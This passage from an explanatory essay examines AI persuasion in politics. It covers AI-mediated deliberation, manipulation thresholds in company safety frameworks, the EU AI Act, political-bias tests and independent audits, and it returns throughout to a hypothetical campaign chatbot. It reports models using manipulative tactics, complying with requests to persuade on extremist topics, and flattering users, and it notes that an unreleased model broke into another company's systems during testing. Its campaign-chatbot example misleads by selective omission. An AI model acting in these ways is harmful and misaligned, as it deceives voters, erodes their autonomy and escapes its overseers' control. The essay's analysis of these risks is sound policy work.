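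Later work has questioned whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms. A statement everyone can accept might leave out the disagreement they most need to discuss. The Habermas Machine reduces this risk because participants write their own opinions and can reject the result, but they read the mediator's summary instead of arguing with each other.

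*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that the Habermas Machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Using representatives would allow far more people to take part, at least nominally. But deliberation strengthens people's judgement only if they do some of it themselves. If one person's representative concedes a point to a neighbour's, neither person has learned anything.

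AI facilitation could also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation when AI facilitated it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that such people avoided would not represent the public, even if the AI treated every participant fairly. In the United States, where Republicans now view AI more favourably than the public overall, the assembly might also lean Republican. Organisers could offer a human mediator as an alternative, but this would lose much of the time and money that AI saves.

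### Deliberation as a standard for AI

Deliberation could also be used to judge chatbots without involving every user. People disagree about which way a good chatbot should move opinions on taxes or climate policy, but they may find it easier to agree on a fair process for changing opinions. For this reason, DeliberationBench, the test developed by Hewitt and colleagues, uses deliberative polls as its standard.

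The test covers 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Opinion changes in the chats tended to match those in the polls, both for proposals about national politics and for those about how chatbots should behave. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern, so the changes seem to have come from discussing the proposals.

Only the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would. They didn't test this, and not having a real opponent could matter in itself.

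A chatbot could pass the test by using misleading arguments that move people in the same direction as a poll, and it could fail by giving them better information than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model. They don't want companies to train models to match the polls.

Companies and outside auditors could adopt this standard without asking the public to install anything. It would still require some trust in the people who organise the polls, because they choose the experts and write the briefing material. Both parties would have to accept those choices as fair, and the polls would have to be recent. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the latest poll, so their test can't yet assess chatbots on one of the issues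 that divide Americans most.

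## Laws and company rules on AI persuasion

Warnings, checking tools and deliberation all take some effort from voters. Rules can instead require that effort from the people who build and use persuasive AI. They can apply when a company builds a model, when someone gives it instructions, when a voter is told what it is, when a campaign distributes its messages, and when an outsider audits the result.

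Suppose Nadia's city holds a referendum on the congestion charge, and the campaign in favour runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells her about the two cities where side-street traffic fell but not the four where it rose. It makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, all true. The chatbot is more likely to break an AI company's rules than the law. At the end of 2026, it would probably be legal in both the EU and the United States if the campaign followed some disclosure rules.

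### Thresholds for manipulative models

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities. They test new models for these abilities and promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

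The company could still release a model that reached the threshold. It would first add safeguards, such as further training and monitoring of users, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then decide whether to release the model. It could consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since one more such model would add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company followed it, they could all weaken their safeguards to match those of the least careful one.

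Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company measures manipulation. The company recruited 610 people in Britain. Some discussed a position with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and could then sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

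The company compares the two groups with an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of every 100 people sign after talking with the model, and 25 of every 100 sign after reading the flashcards. The odds of signing are 40/60 ≈ 0.67 for the model and 25/75 ≈ 0.33 for the flashcards, so the odds ratio is 2. The company investigates further if the results reach an alert level, which it sets below the threshold.

On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. It was not detectably more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stayed far below the alert level. But it used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision. That increase counted for little towards the threshold, which depends mainly on whether people change their minds. The threshold covers what Akbulut and colleagues call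 outcome harm but mostly leaves out process harm, which is a serious omission for anyone who values epistemic autonomy for its own sake.

The measure also can't distinguish manipulation from good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those based on sound reasons. An honest model that explains things very well could therefore score higher than one that lies unconvincingly.

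Results from one setting may not carry over to another. In the larger set of studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model's influence differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that it was weakest on health, and that the company is still working out how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically. These beliefs presumably include political identity, so the test may be missing the beliefs that matter most in a divided country.

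A capability threshold also doesn't cover whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak. It had passed Google DeepMind's manipulation test a few months earlier. Both results can be right, because DeepMind's test measures how much the model influences people and the paper measures whether it will try.

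Finally, the threshold does not depend on how many voters a campaign reaches, so a model well below it could still be used to change the result of a close local referendum.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally had a persuasion threshold too. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its description of the highest persuasion level, a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

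OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion. A risk now has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. The company can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning that thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or that the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
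4. The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without advanced AI.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but severity is the obvious candidate. Researchers can measure persuasion fairly well, and cheap automated conversations with millions of voters would be new. But a dishonestly won referendum wouldn't directly kill anyone, and if a manipulated public elected a government that started a war, many other people's decisions would lie between the chatbot and the deaths. The exclusion therefore follows quite naturally from the definition of severe harm, though it is more debatable whether that definition should leave out the loss of a fair election.

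OpenAI argues that persuasion mostly needs solutions at the level of society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the risk to other parts of the company's work, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations have exposed the Russian and Iranian campaigns, for example, but they catch people who misuse a model after its release, whereas a threshold can delay the release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. thezvi accepts that society has to respond too, but doesn't think this excuses the company from tracking the risk.

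In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, both about cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and its next model, Astra, seemed close to the highest cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place Astra at that level.

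European rules have meanwhile put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory of the code's safety chapter must assess. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, with particular emphasis on long conversations in which people can't detect the influence.

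OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds, so the code sets no common limit on how persuasive a model can be.

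### Instructions and election policies

A threshold wouldn't stop Nadia's chatbot, because a model already on sale is persuasive enough for it. The campaign's instructions make it one-sided, and AI companies have rules about which instructions their models should follow.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company tries to train into its models. It says Claude should actively protect epistemic autonomy. Claude may give evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. As a simple test, the constitution says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

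The constitution acknowledges that people will depend on AI for knowledge, as they depend on doctors and encyclopedias. It describes this dependence as healthy when the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable. These conditions are close to Scanlon's test for relying on other people's judgement.

On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, and writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't count as lying. Claude could therefore write a one-sided leaflet for the campaign's staff, who know what they asked for. But leaving out the four cities in Nadia's conversation would break the constitution's rule against creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

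But a constitution describes what a company is aiming for, and training doesn't always achieve it. Claude models were the most persuasive in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the researchers told them to argue for one side, but those experiments didn't test whether Claude would refuse to hide an important fact. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving several models the evidence from all six cities, instructing them to support the charge, and counting how often they mention the four cities where the evidence is unfavourable.

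Companies also restrict how customers use their products. OpenAI bans customers from using its products to manipulate political views, or for political campaigning or lobbying. If the congestion-charge campaign had built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, it would be breaking the rules even if the chatbot presented all six cities fairly. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

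The broad ban is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether an argument is manipulative. But it also stops honest uses, like that of Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate who used chatbots to reach more voters than his staff could. Neither ban applies to a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

### Tests of even-handedness

Companies have also begun to test whether their models treat political camps alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending a Democratic policy, and the other for one defending the Republican alternative. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

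OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Graders looked for five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Aldahoul and colleagues judged only 64% to 81% of models' answers to political questions neutral. The two figures cover different sets of conversations, since most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, and they also depend on what each team counted as bias.

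A model that writes misleading essays equally readily for both parties could pass Anthropic's test. Nadia's chatbot could run on such a model. These tests help detect a slant in an assistant that nobody has told to take sides, but they don't measure whether the assistant treats any one user fairly.

President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that companies would have to measure political bias in models they wanted to sell to the government. The order doesn't cover how campaigns use chatbots. But companies may prefer to train one version of a model for everyone, so a large buyer's definition of neutrality could affect what ordinary users read.

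The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. A later administration could keep the same purchasing rule and name a different example.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The main ban applies only to systems that meet every condition in the table.

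| Condition | Nadia's chatbot |
|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, because it hides important evidence but says nothing false |
| It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because she lacks the evidence from four of the six cities |
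| It causes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible, but hard to prove for any one voter |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the chatbot changes Nadia's vote, any significant harm to her or anyone else is hard to identify. The Act also covers harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that a misleading campaign harms the whole city if it leads to a bad policy. A court would then have to decide whether the policy was bad, which is the same question voters faced in the referendum.

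Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to many individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which a definition based on significant harm can miss. They also argue that tests before release should count attempts at manipulation, since a company can observe these before anyone is harmed. But a law that punished every such attempt would reach much further into politics, because campaigners have always left out inconvenient facts. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

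A second rule in the Act fits Nadia's chatbot better. It classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to influence how people vote and voters are directly exposed to their output. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but these duties don't apply yet.

### Disclosure and deepfakes

Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. A narrower California rule, in force since 2019, forbids anyone to use a bot to influence a vote while deliberately misleading people about whether it is human. The congestion-charge campaign could comply with both rules by putting "AI assistant" at the top of the chat.

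That probably wouldn't protect Nadia much. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label made no detectable difference to a campaign chatbot's influence, but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved it. Neither rule requires a campaign to publish its chatbot's instructions. A law could, but the case for one is an inference from a single experiment in which participants had just read the instructions, and many real voters would click past them.

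More than half of US states have laws about political deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video. Most of these laws require a label or forbid the deceptive use of deepfakes shortly before an election. They wouldn't affect a text chatbot that makes true claims about traffic.

Courts have struck down some of the stricter laws. In 2024 California banned materially deceptive AI-made content about candidates around election time. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 because it violated the right to free speech. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

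These rulings are consistent with many earlier American cases. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. In 2012 it decided that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. If the law protects many political lies, it almost certainly protects a campaign that describes two cities truthfully and leaves out four others. Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules for organised campaigns. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend money on elections but upheld a requirement to name the sponsors of political advertisements.

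### Political advertising and speed limits

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, governs how campaigns distribute their messages. A political advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, and readers must be able to find out how much it cost and which vote it concerns. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only if those people gave them the data and explicitly agreed to this use. They may not use sensitive data, such as data about political opinions or health, to profile people.

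The regulation covers messages that a campaign spreads by any means, so it should apply to Nadia's chatbot. It was written with advertisements in mind, though. If Nadia mentions her son's asthma and the chatbot replies with a figure about children's lungs, it has used health data to persuade her, but it is unclear whether answering what someone has just typed counts as profiling. The regulation also doesn't require balance, so the campaign could still leave out the four cities.

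Compliance can be so burdensome that companies withdraw. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took effect. That removed some manipulative advertisements, but also a cheap way for small parties to introduce themselves.

US rules on distribution are patchier. After someone used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home from a primary in 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls. So campaigns generally need someone's consent before using an AI-generated voice to call their mobile phone. This requirement could slow the spread of AI agents that phone voters, but it doesn't apply to chatbots on websites.

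A more ambitious idea is to limit how much a persuasive chatbot may write, or how fast. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the length and speed of human debaters, it lost its persuasive advantage over them. The policy is inferred from that result, and nobody has tried it outside an experiment. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't show whether limiting only one would work.

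A campaign could also make up for the limit by holding more conversations. The unrestricted AI moved people by about 13.8 points and the restricted one by about 9.6, so a campaign with the restricted AI would need about 1.4 times as many conversations (13.8 / 9.6) for the same total effect. The extra computing would cost little, but finding 40% more voters could be hard because few want to talk to a campaign at all.

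The limit would also have a drawback for voters, because people who talked with the slower AI felt that they had learned less. If the limit covered all political conversations, Nadia would find it harder to get a detailed answer from an honest assistant, so it would have to apply only to chatbots instructed to persuade. Regulators would then need to know what each chatbot had been instructed to do, and it might be simpler to show those instructions to Nadia.

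American courts would probably be sceptical of a speed limit set by law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because they reduced the quantity of political speech. Supporters of a speed limit could cite *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), in which the Court let a city ban loud and raucous loudspeaker trucks. But the trucks disturbed people who hadn't asked to listen, while Nadia opened the chat herself. A company could avoid the legal problem by adopting the limit voluntarily.

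### What an independent audit could find

Most of these rules depend on information that only companies and campaigns have, though outside audits could make some of it available. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. The EU code of practice also calls for outside evaluators in many risk assessments.

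A persuasion audit could use the same kind of access. Auditors could compare an assistant's actual instructions with its published ones, and look for recent changes like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. They could also run a randomised experiment to test whether ordinary conversations shift people's views towards one side.

The size of that experiment depends on how small an effect they want to find. With ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d points is about:

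15.7 × (25 / d)²

Detecting an effect of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per group. Detecting 1 point takes about 9,800, which a large company could afford but a university team might not. Auditors are therefore likely to catch heavy-handed persuasion but miss a faint slant. Somewhat reassuringly, Velez and colleagues found that quiet persuasion achieved very little. They argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have much influence, which is easier to regulate.

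An audit of the company that made the model might not reveal what Nadia's chatbot is doing, because the campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions later. Auditors would also need access to the campaign's chatbot, or the company would have to monitor its customers' political instructions. Monitoring would give the company a detailed view of every campaign that used its product, including campaigns that wanted to regulate the company.

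### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

A regulator with the power to ban manipulative political speech could use it against opponents. Suppose a mayor supports a congestion charge and appoints the official who enforces the ban. The official might decide that the opposing campaign's chatbot manipulates people when it describes a shopkeeper who fears bankruptcy, but that the mayor's side is offering relevant evidence when it tells a story about a child with asthma. He might sincerely believe this, since people tend to find their own side's emotional appeals more reasonable.

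Better definitions would help only a little. Even the researchers who built DISARM, who had no stake in an election, agreed only moderately on which replies were manipulative. The threat of a fine could also make campaigns avoid strong but fair arguments, and small campaigns without lawyers would probably be the most cautious.

One reply is that if the law doesn't define manipulation, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still do, in documents that voters never approved and that the companies can change whenever they like. This is a good argument for making companies publish their rules and test results, but a weaker one for having the state define manipulation. A campaign can't switch governments if it dislikes the state's definition, but it can often avoid one company's rules by using another company's model or an open one.

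Some supporters of regulation also question whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. Even if other courts agreed, that wouldn't settle Nadia's case, because the people in the campaign have a right to argue for the charge and she has an interest in hearing them.

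Rules on AI persuasion are easiest to defend when they don't require anyone to judge an argument. An official can check whether a chatbot disclosed that it was AI, named its sponsor and published its instructions without deciding whether its arguments were fair. Laws against lying about the date of an election or the location of a polling station are also fairly safe, because the facts are easy to establish and no honest campaign has a reason to misstate them.

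For Nadia's chatbot, this would mean publishing an instruction such as "mention only the cities where traffic fell". The campaign could still give that instruction, but its opponents and local journalists could read it. The campaign might write a vaguer instruction to avoid embarrassment, so auditors would have to compare the published instruction with what the chatbot did.

Officials could still enforce these rules selectively by investigating only one side's missing labels. The United States tries to prevent this by allowing no more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members to come from one party and requiring four votes for most important decisions. This makes it hard for either party to use the commission against the other, but it has also often caused deadlock.
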